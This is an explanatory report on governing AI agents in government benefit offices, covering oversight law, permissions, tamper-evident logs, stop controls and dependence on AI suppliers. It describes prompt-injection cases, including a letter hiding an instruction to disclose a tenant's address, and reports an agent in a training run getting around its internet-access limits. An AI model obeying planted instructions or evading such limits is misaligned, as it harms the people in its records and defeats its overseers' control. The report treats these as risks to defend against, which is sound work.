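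Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, but it generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Agencies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as benefit eligibility, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

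Canada's rule is the strictest of the four because a person must make the final decision in a high-impact case, however well the system performs. The American memorandum gives agencies more discretion to decide what oversight is suitable, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in a particular case after giving written reasons. None of the four sets a minimum time per file or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an agency could formally comply with Canada's rule while its officials approve 140 files a day.

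### Approval once, or oversight every day

Offices also need to be organised so that they can keep monitoring an agent after its launch. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials (three federal, two state and one municipal) about how their agencies control digital projects and what would have to change for AI agents.

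The officials described control as a series of one-off approvals. A project team goes to the data protection, cyber security and accessibility officers when it starts something new, uses new kinds of data or adds a feature. These officers usually work in separate units and can veto a project. After approving it, they generally don't treat oversight as ongoing work. Only one of the six officials knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI.

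Relations between compliance units and project teams were often adversarial. The units sent projects back for repeated changes, and some teams reduced a project's scope before showing it to them. That may have stopped some risky ideas early, but it also gives teams a reason to tell the units as little as possible. Officials who had worked in mixed teams that included compliance experts from the start reported more success.

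Periodic approval suits agents badly because their behaviour can change between approvals. If a supplier updates the underlying model in June, an approval from March is little evidence of how the agent now reads a tenancy agreement. Schmitz and colleagues propose that the departments using an agent should oversee it daily, while a central team coordinates them and keeps specialist tasks such as testing and occasional audits. A housing office would notice much sooner than a data protection officer that an agent had begun to misread leases. The office would need screens that describe the problem in the language of housing benefit rather than in technical measurements.

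The proposal has two difficulties. Several officials said their colleagues were already overworked and saw supervising imperfect tools as a further burden. Caseworkers who use an agent all day may also come to overlook the same things it does, so the researchers would keep some oversight at the centre.

Six interviews are too few to show how common these arrangements are in Germany or elsewhere. The officials had all attended a course on AI that one of the researchers coordinated, and most people on the course declined to be interviewed. Those who volunteered probably want to use AI more than their colleagues do, and may find compliance units more obstructive. A data protection officer might value the same meetings as the only time anyone asked about claimants' privacy.

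### When there are too few people to approve everything

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". Rojas blamed cuts to staff and contractors, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). He wants agents to do the work and report back, but only with minimal permissions and on networks that the agency has analysed and monitors continuously.

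Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same event. He compared the situation to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible for what happens. The Government of Canada's guide to agents likewise says that accountable public servants should make the final decisions in many federal settings.

The staffing arithmetic supports Rojas. An agency that has lost a tenth of its staff is unlikely to find 71 people to approve an agent's decisions, and if it gives the job to 20, each has less than a minute per file. But he was speaking as a security official, and his conditions mainly limit the damage that an agent can do to a network. An agent with minimal permissions on a well-monitored network can still refuse food aid to a family that qualifies. Phogat's point about responsibility also holds despite the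 cuts, since the head of an agency can answer for a system without approving each of its actions. And an agency that is short of staff must still obey a law that reserves the decision for a person, so it would have to automate less or ask the legislature to change the law.

Where the law allows a choice, an office can spend its reviewers' time on the decisions most likely to hurt someone. If 1,000 of the 10,000 daily decisions refuse or cut a benefit, and officials spend 10 minutes on each of these before it takes effect, the office needs about 24 reviewers. Another 14 could spend 10 minutes on each of 600 decisions chosen at random from the rest. These 38 reviewers are about half as many as the office would need to spend 3 minutes on every decision, and they would have time to open the documents.

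This arrangement still misses most awards that are too low, because an underpaid claimant has received neither a refusal nor a cut. The tenant whose award was based on last month's income is one such claimant. If her letter states the income the office used, she can at least see that it is wrong.

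## Permissions, records, shutdown and audit

An AI agent without permission to change bank details cannot redirect a tenant's rent, even when nobody is checking its work. Limits like this apply to all of an office's 10,000 daily decisions, including the thousands that no official will look at. They restrict how much damage a wrong decision can do and how long the damage lasts, though they don't make an award correct.

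The Government of Canada bases its guide to AI agents on two principles. Bounded autonomy means limiting an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope in advance, which makes harmful actions less likely. Recoverability is the ability to pause an agent, undo its actions and return to a safe state, which reduces the harm from mistakes that still happen. Designers should assume that someone will eventually compromise an agent, one of its tools or its login details. Departments should consider an agent only if they have defined its purpose and the limits of its decisions, have named someone accountable, and can test and monitor the risks.

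### Limits set before work starts

Every agent needs a named owner. Under Canada's guide, the owner remains accountable even when the agent acts alone within its permissions, and is also accountable for any other agents it starts. If the owner leaves, the department should pause the agent until someone else formally takes over. Otherwise the agent could keep sending letters for months after the only person who understood its settings had changed jobs.

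The agent also needs its own identity. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that people commonly give agents their personal login details. If a caseworker does this, the log shows that her account opened a file, but not whether she or the agent did. If the agent did, she could truthfully deny an action recorded as hers.

Least access, or "least privilege" in security terms, means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. The agent requests a token from a central server. The token is a digitally signed pass that identifies the agent and whoever it is acting for, lists the records it may read and sets an expiry time. The tax register checks the token before releasing any records. In the tenant's case, a token might let the agent read one person's income for 15 minutes. Many early agents instead use a permanent key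 that gives access to everything a service offers, and anyone who finds the key in a settings file can use it.

Short-lived tokens offer little protection if attackers can forge new ones. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

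Canada's guide recommends read-only access by default, with the agent allowed to view records and write drafts. Designers add permission to send, update or publish only for the step that needs it. Staff see a label such as "draft only" and a short list of what the agent can and cannot do.

Limiting how many actions an agent can take reduces the damage from faults that begin when nobody is at work. Suppose an agent starts making wrong changes to a register at 6 p.m. on Friday, and staff notice at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. At seven changes a minute, it makes 26,460 wrong changes. A limit of 50 an hour cuts that to 3,150. If the agent has to stop after 200 changes until an official restarts it, it makes at most 200. Tight limits also stop correct work, so an office facing a surge of claims needs someone with the authority to raise them and a set date for lowering them again.

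### Records and alerts

Canada's guide calls for a full log of the agent's actions in a system that the agent cannot change. Each time the agent uses a tool, the log should record the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of information the agent passed to it. To protect privacy, the log should omit the actual values unless oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires them. Benefit decisions probably require them, because an entry showing only that the agent used "an income figure" would not reveal that it used 1,800 instead of 1,200.

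One common way to expose later tampering is to chain the entries together:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is an entry, and H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, hᵢ. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before it, changing entry 500 changes every fingerprint from that point on. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the office should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside body, such as the audit office. The chain cannot reveal actions that nobody logged, so investigators also need to compare the agent's log with the registers' own records of who used them.

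An alert is most useful when an attempted action triggers it, before the action takes effect. One blocked request to open a file outside the agent's caseload may be a harmless mistake, but 40 in an hour suggest that something has changed.

Other problems build up slowly, and Canada's guide calls them "automation drift". An agent's output may become less accurate as data and settings change, or staff may start treating its rankings as decisions. The guide recommends spot checks and suggests that experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results. The comparison may show that the agent needs correcting or the staff need retraining.

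### Stopping, reversing and retiring an agent

The stop control has to be outside the agent, because an agent that is misreading its other instructions may also misread an instruction to stop. An office can cut off the agent's access to tools and registers, but this may not take effect immediately. If a register checks only the signature and expiry time of the agent's access token, an eight-hour token may remain usable for up to eight hours after staff try to revoke it. The register could check every request with the issuing server, but it would then stop working whenever that server failed.

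Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. If the agent has closed a tenant's old claim but not yet opened the new one, an abrupt stop leaves her with neither. Staff need a list of unfinished cases and a way to complete them without the agent.

After a fault, the office has to be able to reverse the agent's changes one by one. To do this, staff need to know every change the agent has made since the fault began and what each record contained before. Restoring the whole register from Friday's copy would be simpler, but it would also erase a correct change of address that a citizen entered on Saturday.

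When an office no longer needs an agent, Canada's guide tells it to remove the agent's access, archive the required records and write down what it learned. Removing access matters because a forgotten login can still open the files the agent used. The records matter because a claimant may appeal long after the office has shut down the agent that prepared the decision on her claim.

### Canada's ticket-closing agent

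The Government of Canada applies these safeguards to its hypothetical service-centre agent, whose draft replies trigger ticket closures during a surge. In the safer version, the agent cannot send final replies or change a ticket's status. If it attempts something that would close a ticket, it automatically pauses and alerts the team. Employees can stop the agent with one click and have already tested how to reopen tickets. When the agent still triggers closures during the surge, employees notice immediately, find the affected tickets in the log and reopen them.

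Even in this version, limiting the agent's permissions was not enough, because the ticketing system still closed tickets automatically. A list of permissions that covers only an agent's direct actions will miss side effects like this, so alerts have to cover the tickets as well as the agent's commands. The guide also invented the successful outcome, so the example illustrates a design but does not show that it works.

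In the guide's other hypothetical case, a monitoring agent follows instructions hidden in a document and exposes sensitive information. A safer version of the agent has read-only access, can take only a few actions, such as tagging a document or sending it for review, and receives plain text without links or scripts. External sharing is off by default. Hidden instructions might still mislead this agent, but the agent could do little more than apply a wrong tag.

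### Which actions need approval

Canada's guide calls for a person to confirm any agent action that changes the state of a system, such as sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating a record. Confirmation is not needed if the action has a demonstrably low impact and staff can trivially reverse it. Where an action cannot be fully reversed, departments should offer previews, approvals and ways to correct the result, and lawyers should identify uses where an agent would be inappropriate.

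A simple calculation shows why reversal matters so much. With p and c again standing for the agent's error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch, let D be the damage that remains after the office has reversed the action as far as it can, and C the cost of a review. If we ignore the correct actions that reviewers spoil, approval is worth its cost when:

p × c × D > C

Suppose a review costs £5, the agent gets 1% of actions wrong and reviewers catch half of those errors. Review is then worth its cost only if the remaining damage from each error exceeds 5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = £1,000. An error in a draft that staff can delete does far less damage than that. A mistaken payment might exceed the threshold if the family has already spent the money and now owes it to the state.

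If the agent's error rate fell to 0.1%, the threshold would rise to £10,000. A government should reserve the gravest decisions, such as deportation, for a person regardless of p, because the formula would allow an agent to make them without review if its error rate were low enough. The table applies both the formula and this exception, using the four autonomy levels.

| Action | What the office can undo | What may remain | Highest suitable level |
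|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter | Everything, by deleting it | Nothing | 3 |
| Changing a file's status | Nearly everything, if no other office has acted on it | A delay or a missed deadline | 3, with an automatic pause |
| Paying a benefit | Part of it, by a top-up or recovery | Debt, or rent paid late | 3 for small increases, 2 for cuts and new bank accounts |
| Disclosing a person's address | Nothing | The recipient still knows it | 2 |
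| Deporting someone | Very little, even if the person returns | Detention, separation or danger abroad | 1 |

An action can also become harder to reverse with time. An official can easily correct a tenant's status at noon, but by the next morning the tax office may have cancelled her discount because of the error. If the register holds the agent's changes for 24 hours before sharing them, staff have a day to correct mistakes before other offices act on them. The same delay would hurt a claimant who needs an emergency payment that evening, so the office should set the delay separately for each kind of action.

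### What binds Australian agencies

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency covers much the same ground in its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, published in June 2026. Unlike Canada's guide, the addendum consistently separates what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do.

| Subject | Agencies "must" | Agencies "should" |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Make a person accountable for agents' decisions and let people intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions | Set up a layer of software that assigns tasks to agents and manages errors |
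| Access | Give each agent a unique identity and only the access it needs | List each agent's tools and keep approvals for high-impact ones |
| Workflow | Define the goals and the order of tasks | Build approvals into the workflow so that agents cannot bypass them |
| Failure | Design rollbacks and set minimum requirements for kill switches | Provide fallbacks for when a tool fails |
| Monitoring | Monitor agents continuously | Run a central "control tower" |
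| Memory | Remove an agent's own data and memory when retiring it | Govern what agents store and for how long |

The division between compulsory and advisable measures is odd in places. For example, a kill switch is compulsory, but a design that stops agents from bypassing approvals is only advisable. Many of the compulsory items also list what they "may include", so an agency must monitor its agents, for instance, but can largely choose how.

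Even "must" is weaker here than the word suggests, because the addendum describes itself as best practice guidance that agencies "are expected to apply". When the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) launched the parent standard, it only encouraged agencies to begin applying it. The government's separate policy on responsible use of AI does make some duties mandatory, including the appointment of accountable officials. The second version of that policy took effect on 15 December 2025, according to eCommerceNews Australia's *AI agents are joining the public service* (2026).

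Agencies also have to publish statements about their use of AI. *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, an automated tracker from ANU Cybernetics, covers 126 agencies, of which 112 have published statements, 11 are exempt and three have yet to publish. It also records stock phrases that spread from one agency's statement to another, and rates one department's text "0% bespoke". It is therefore easy to verify that an agency has published a statement, but the statement may reveal little about any particular AI agent.

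Two of the addendum's provisions could weaken later investigations. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests explaining decisions by prompting a model to "think step-by-step" and recording the output. Because a model's explanations can be unreliable, a record of what the agent read and did is better evidence. The Digital Transformation Agency also tells agencies that are retiring an agent to ensure that its tools, logs and resources are "properly removed or repurposed". Agencies should read this together with their record-keeping duties, or they could delete evidence that a claimant needs for an appeal.

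### American standards for agent identity

NIST and its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) are working on the narrower problem of how a computer system can verify which agent is making a request, for whom, and with what authority. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out the plan in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposing to adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which governs how systems issue access tokens. They also asked how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to make its log tamper-proof.

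More than 600 responses followed, and on 27 October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat every agent as an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Each agent should have minimal, temporary and revocable access and leave a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter, and people should become involved as the stakes rise.

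The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. This matters in a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without access to a record tricks an agent that has access into using that access for them. Suppose a violent former partner sends the housing office a letter with a hidden instruction to reply with the tenant's new address. NIST's answer is to delegate to the agent only the authority that one case needs, and to have a separate program apply the access rules, always giving the same answer to the same request. The letter may then change what the agent requests without changing what the program allows.

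NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. The NCCoE has yet to run its demonstrations or write the practice guide intended as its main product. By mid-November it had released a summary of the comments and was taking feedback on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) In a related project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals in early December.

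The February plan focused on agents inside an organisation and left out agents from untrusted outside sources. The October principles cover consumer uses too, but a benefits office has little control over a claimant's own agent. NIST acknowledges that organisations may struggle to tell such an agent from a person, especially if the claimant has shared her password with it.

### Reconstructing a decision

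An audit office needs a complete list of an agency's systems and decisions, because it cannot sample cases it doesn't know about. Inspectors need access to the running system, so that they can test it with cases of their own. In an appeal, a court needs the evidence and reasons for one person's decision. To reconstruct that decision, any of them would need:

- the version of the model, its instructions and the benefit rules in force that day
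- the documents and register entries the agent read, as they stood at the time
- every action it took, with the tool, the time and the result
- the name of any official who approved the decision, and what the official saw

It is easy to overlook what the records showed when the agent made its decision. Suppose the agent awarded the tenant 260 because the tax register still showed her old income. If someone updates the register before her appeal, the judge will see an income that supports an award of 440 and nothing to explain why she received less. Running the agent again wouldn't settle the question, because the result may differ.

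The records managers' association RIMPA (2026) points out that Australian agencies responding to an information request must show that they took reasonable steps to find the documents. If an AI agent does the searching, the agency needs a record of which collections the agent searched and which it left out.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) left out of its AI inventory several tools that contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). More than a quarter of the inventory's entries did not explain how the system would benefit the agency. GAO also found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop AI tools.

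The Small Business Administration, which supports small firms with loans and contracts, published none of the inventories due from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, the trade publication MeriTalk reports. It had used a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loan programmes since at least 2021, according to FedScoop. It kept an internal inventory in 2024 but did not publish it, citing missing documentation and staff turnover.

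GAO examined the AI inventories of 20 agencies for the 2022 financial year and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of them. At 11 agencies, the number of reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though better reporting may account for part of the rise. These audits covered lists of AI systems in general, not logs of what agents did, so they cannot show whether an agency could reconstruct an agent's decision. But an agency that does not know which systems it runs is unlikely to have a complete log for each of them.

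### Whether the rules slow useful work

Federal agencies told GAO that they found it hard to comply with federal policies while keeping up with generative AI. The Australian addendum shows why, since it adds 25 criteria to a standard whose numbering already reaches 147. A small team that wants an agent to sort its mail may reasonably abandon the plan rather than work through them all.

Whether this work is worthwhile depends on how much time the agent saves. Suppose the permissions, logs and tests for an agent take 300 hours of staff time. If the agent saves 150 hours a month, as Germany's employment agency hopes its pilot will, it recovers that time in two months. An agent that saves 10 hours a month would take two and a half years. Agents that save little time are worthwhile only if the rules are lighter for those that just read and draft, or if departments share the same identity system,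 logs and stop controls. Canada's guide recommends shared approaches partly for this reason.

Some limits on an agent's access also save work. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. An agent that can reach only the current case needs fewer approvals. Canada's guide adds that narrow permissions make it easier to start a pilot, because the department can widen them as it gains experience.

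But narrow permissions can make an agent less useful, since part of its value is in finding steps that nobody planned. An agent that cannot open the tenancy register has to pass the case to an official whenever a lease is unclear. An office could record which of the agent's requests the system blocks and how often staff then carry them out by hand. If staff carry out the same blocked request 50 times without finding a problem, the permission is probably too narrow.

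Nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work together in government. Canada's cases are hypothetical, Australia's addendum is only months old and the NCCoE has not finished its demonstrations. None of the three has published a comparison of errors or incidents with and without the controls. The individual methods have a longer record in ordinary computer security, but agents may place greater demands on them. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may gain more by exploiting a software flaw or finding a forgotten login.

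Canada's guide suggests three measures that would help fill the gap: the time taken to pause an agent, the time taken to repair the damage, and the number of cases affected. An office could collect them in a drill by having an agent close 100 tickets in a test copy of the office's system, without warning the staff on duty.

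## Dependence on AI suppliers and working without them

An office can rehearse pausing its AI agent at a quiet time, but its supplier, a court or a foreign government can also stop the agent, perhaps during a surge of claims. The office may learn of this from an error message. UK Parliament's *UK digital sovereignty strategy* (2026), a motion signed by 49 MPs, warns that poor planning for exit and substitution exposes the public sector to withdrawn services, sanctions, supplier failure and one-sided changes to terms.

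### How a public body loses access

The table gives typical patterns, not measurements.

| Cause | Usual warning | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | Minutes to days |
| Safety pause by the supplier | Little or none | Days to months |
| Sanctions or export controls | Hours, if any | Until a government lifts them |
| Contract or political dispute | Days to months | Months, or permanently |
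| Retirement of a model | Months | Permanently |
| Price rise | Until the contract ends | Permanently |

When a supplier retires a model it usually offers a successor, which the office has to test afresh before it switches.

A price rise affects an agency more slowly. Several AI companies, including Anthropic, offered their services to US federal agencies for $1 a year each, which doesn't show what an agency will pay once its staff depend on the tool. If moving to another supplier would cost an agency £3 million, its current supplier can charge almost that much extra in total before the agency would save money by leaving.

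Sanctions can reach public bodies through the companies that serve them. Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026) records a Commons debate in March 2026 in which an MP pointed out that the United States could add British companies to its "entity list" and immediately cut them off from cloud services, software and AI tools. In the same debate, another MP, Martin Wrigley, cited the International Criminal Court's loss of Microsoft systems. Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court as a whole.

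### The US government's ban on Claude

The best evidence on public bodies that lost an AI supplier comes from the US federal government. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. The defence secretary also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

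FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes what several agencies did next. The Straits Times' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* adds details on the State and health departments.

| Agency | Use of Claude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | Moved "easily" to rival tools, according to a spokesman |
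| State Department | StateChat, a chatbot that thousands of staff use for summaries, drafts and translation | Switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within three days |
| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries and drafts, in a trial | Stopped almost at once and expected no effect on its work |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned | Had no clear alternative when the ban began |
| Health and Human Services | Department-wide access | Switched it off and pointed staff to ChatGPT and Gemini |

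StateChat already ran on several models, and a source close to the system said the ban had shown this was the right choice. But the replacement model, GPT-4.1, was weaker, and The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls it outdated.

These moves were easy largely because the tools wrote code and drafts for staff who could check them. None of these agencies is known to have lost an agent that decided or paid claims, so the ban doesn't show that an office could replace one over a weekend. Most of the accounts also come from the agencies themselves, and none measures how much slower or worse the work became.

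The ban also exposed hidden dependence on Anthropic. FedScoop reviewed the AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which is almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory didn't mention Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude in its cyber security centre through a product from Andesite AI, which accessed the model through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's head of public sector knew of six agencies that had ended contracts or stopped using its tools by late March, and ten more that had contracts or used its tools through third parties, according to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*.

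By April the government had not given agencies any government-wide instructions for carrying out the president's post, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A federal judge in California blocked the ban in March and ruled in August that the designation was illegal. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Even if Anthropic won both cases, the Pentagon would not have to use its products again, according to Engadget's *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*.

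Parts of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. The effect on the agency's work is not publicly known.

### Fable 5 and OpenAI's pause

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that an export control order barred all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone. It believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but disagreed that the flaw justified a recall.

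Active Fable sessions ended with an error, and requests from customers' own software failed, according to the Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (AM.ee). New sessions in Anthropic's apps ran on an older Claude model. Customers regained access on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

The UK's AI minister said the suspension had affected British customers, but no public body is known to have lost a service. The model was only three days old, so few could have built a service on it. A similar order would do far more damage if a benefits agency had relied on the model for a year. The agency couldn't avoid the order by limiting use of the model to its own staff, since almost all employees of a British or German agency are foreign nationals under American law.

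The informationmatters newsletter *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) reports that a US restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ended after twelve days that same summer. The restriction's effect on public bodies is also unknown.

OpenAI's pause in September began after an agent in a training run got around a limit on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The wording was broad enough to include customers' agents, but press reports described a pause in training. No public body is known to have lost a service. If the pause had reached customers, a housing office's agent could still have drafted letters from text that staff pasted in, but it could not have fetched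 an income record or opened a case.

### What two suppliers share

A second supplier seems the obvious precaution. If each of two suppliers is available 99.5% of the time, each is down for about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once for about 13 minutes a year (0.005² of the year).

Even a few common-cause failures make that time much longer. Let u be the share of time each supplier is down, and β the share of that downtime that comes from a cause common to both. The share of time when both are down is then:

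U = βu + ((1 − β)u)²

If a tenth of the downtime is shared, U = 0.0005 + 0.0045² ≈ 0.00052, or about 4.6 hours a year. That is 21 times as long as with independent failures.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Both suppliers down, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |
| 100% | 44 hours |

A third supplier with the same shared weakness would save only about 11 minutes of the 4.6 hours. Halving the shared part, for example by moving one supplier to a different cloud, would save more than two hours. An office therefore needs to know what its suppliers have in common:

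- **Cloud hosts.** Two AI companies may rent computers in the same data centres.
- **Chips.** A shortage or a flaw in one manufacturer's chips can affect all the companies that use them.
- **Base models.** Two products with different names may both send their requests to Claude.
- **Software.** The office may reach both models through one login service or one program that passes on requests.

Suppliers can also be subject to the same government. An office that had used Anthropic's newest model with OpenAI's as a backup would have faced American restrictions on both in one summer. The 99.5% figure covers only ordinary faults, not government restrictions. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, about ten times the 44 hours of downtime a year that the figure implies.

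### A plan for working without the agent

Continuity planning starts with a list of the office's functions, ranked by how soon people would come to harm if each one stopped. Each function gets a minimum service level and a maximum recovery time. The figures below are for an invented housing-benefit office. The office would need the same plan if its own government ordered AI systems switched off in an emergency.

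| Function | Minimum during a disruption | Maximum time to full recovery | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency payments | 100% | 4 hours | Staff decide from a printed checklist |
| Regular payments | 100% | 1 day | Repeat last month's payment and correct it later |
| New claims | 50% | 5 days | A second supplier, with staff covering until it works |
| Changes of circumstances | 25% | 10 days | Staff take cases that threaten a tenancy first |
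| Routine reviews | None | 60 days | Wait |

The office has to check that it can meet these levels. Say it normally receives 100 emergency requests, 1,000 new claims, 500 changes and 400 reviews a day, while regular payments run on ordinary software. The minimum is 100 + 500 + 125 = 725 cases a day. If a caseworker can decide ten cases a day without agents, the office needs 73 caseworkers. It can meet the minimum if it still has 100, but not if it has cut its staff to 50.

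The list should also name every product that contains an AI model. The US health department told its divisions to identify their dependencies and possible alternatives only after it had switched Claude off.

To change suppliers quickly, the office needs its case files, the agent's instructions and its test cases in ordinary formats on its own systems. Instructions written for one model may work badly on another, so staff need the test cases to find out within hours whether a replacement is good enough. The contract can require the supplier to give notice before retiring a model and to help with the move. Anthropic says it offered the US government such help during a dispute, but an office shouldn't have to rely on a supplier volunteering it.

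A second supplier also needs regular work. If it handles 5% of ordinary claims, staff will notice when a password expires or a changed form causes the model to make mistakes. The office pays for two systems, which may be hard to justify in a budget until one of them fails.

### Open-weight models as a reserve

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. An office that stores a copy on its own computers can keep using the model if the developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government bans exports.

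The best open-weight models are weaker than the best commercial ones. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability, with 58 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, 2026). Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open-weight model (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). A benefits office can't tell from this gap of about 12 points how many more claims the weaker model would get wrong. That model may read payslips just as well but do worse on a disputed disability claim, so the office has to run both models on its own test cases.

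TechRadar's *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty* argues that for many public tasks, a specialised model that the office controls is worth more than a large general one. Its author runs an AI company that would benefit from that conclusion, but the argument is plausible for narrow work such as sorting documents.

Running a local model as a backup requires computers that would sit idle most of the year. If an office handles 10,000 files a day and each takes 20,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), the computers must process about 2,300 tokens a second around the clock. Using the local model only for the 1,000 most urgent files each day cuts this to about 230. The office also needs people who can update and repair the system, and it should keep paper forms and printed rules in case the network fails too.

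### Whether staff can still do the work

A manual fallback depends on staff remembering how to decide a claim. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines an accounting firm that gave up software which had long automated part of its work. The accountants had lost some of the understanding they needed to do that work themselves, and neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss. This is the closest parallel to casework, but it covers only one firm.

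Some skills survive disuse better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Caseworkers might similarly remember how to enter an award but hesitate over which of two income figures to believe.

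Skills may also fade quickly. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after AI was introduced there. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

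None of this research measured how well benefit caseworkers resume work after an agent stops, but an office can find out by running drills. For example, agents might double the output of an office with 100 caseworkers to 2,000 claims a day. If everyone there worked without agents one day in 20, the office would decide 39,000 claims over the 20 days instead of 40,000, a loss of 2.5%. Having a different five caseworkers work without agents each day would reduce output by the same amount and avoid a sudden drop in service.

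A useful drill includes the cases staff find hardest, and someone has to check the decisions for mistakes, because speed alone doesn't show that staff can do the work. Drills matter most for recruits who joined after the AI agents arrived, but these recruits need to learn the manual work first because they have never done it. Britain's benefits department could quickly move extra staff to its phones after the November attack, but answering calls takes less training than deciding disputed claims.

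### What national ownership buys

Fable 5's suspension strengthened calls for "sovereign AI", AI that a country controls well enough to keep running when foreign companies or governments withdraw. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain could find its access "cut off at the whim of its partners", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

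In September the British government accepted that single points of failure were a risk. Koopman (2026) reports in *Labour warned UK at risk of foreign tech giants 'pulling the plug'* that the government plans to diversify suppliers, build more at home and work with allies, but not to make the country self-sufficient. The opposition Liberal Democrats replied that ministers still had no plan for a sudden cut-off. The criticism has some force, since new suppliers take years to develop and access can end within an evening, as it did with Fable 5.

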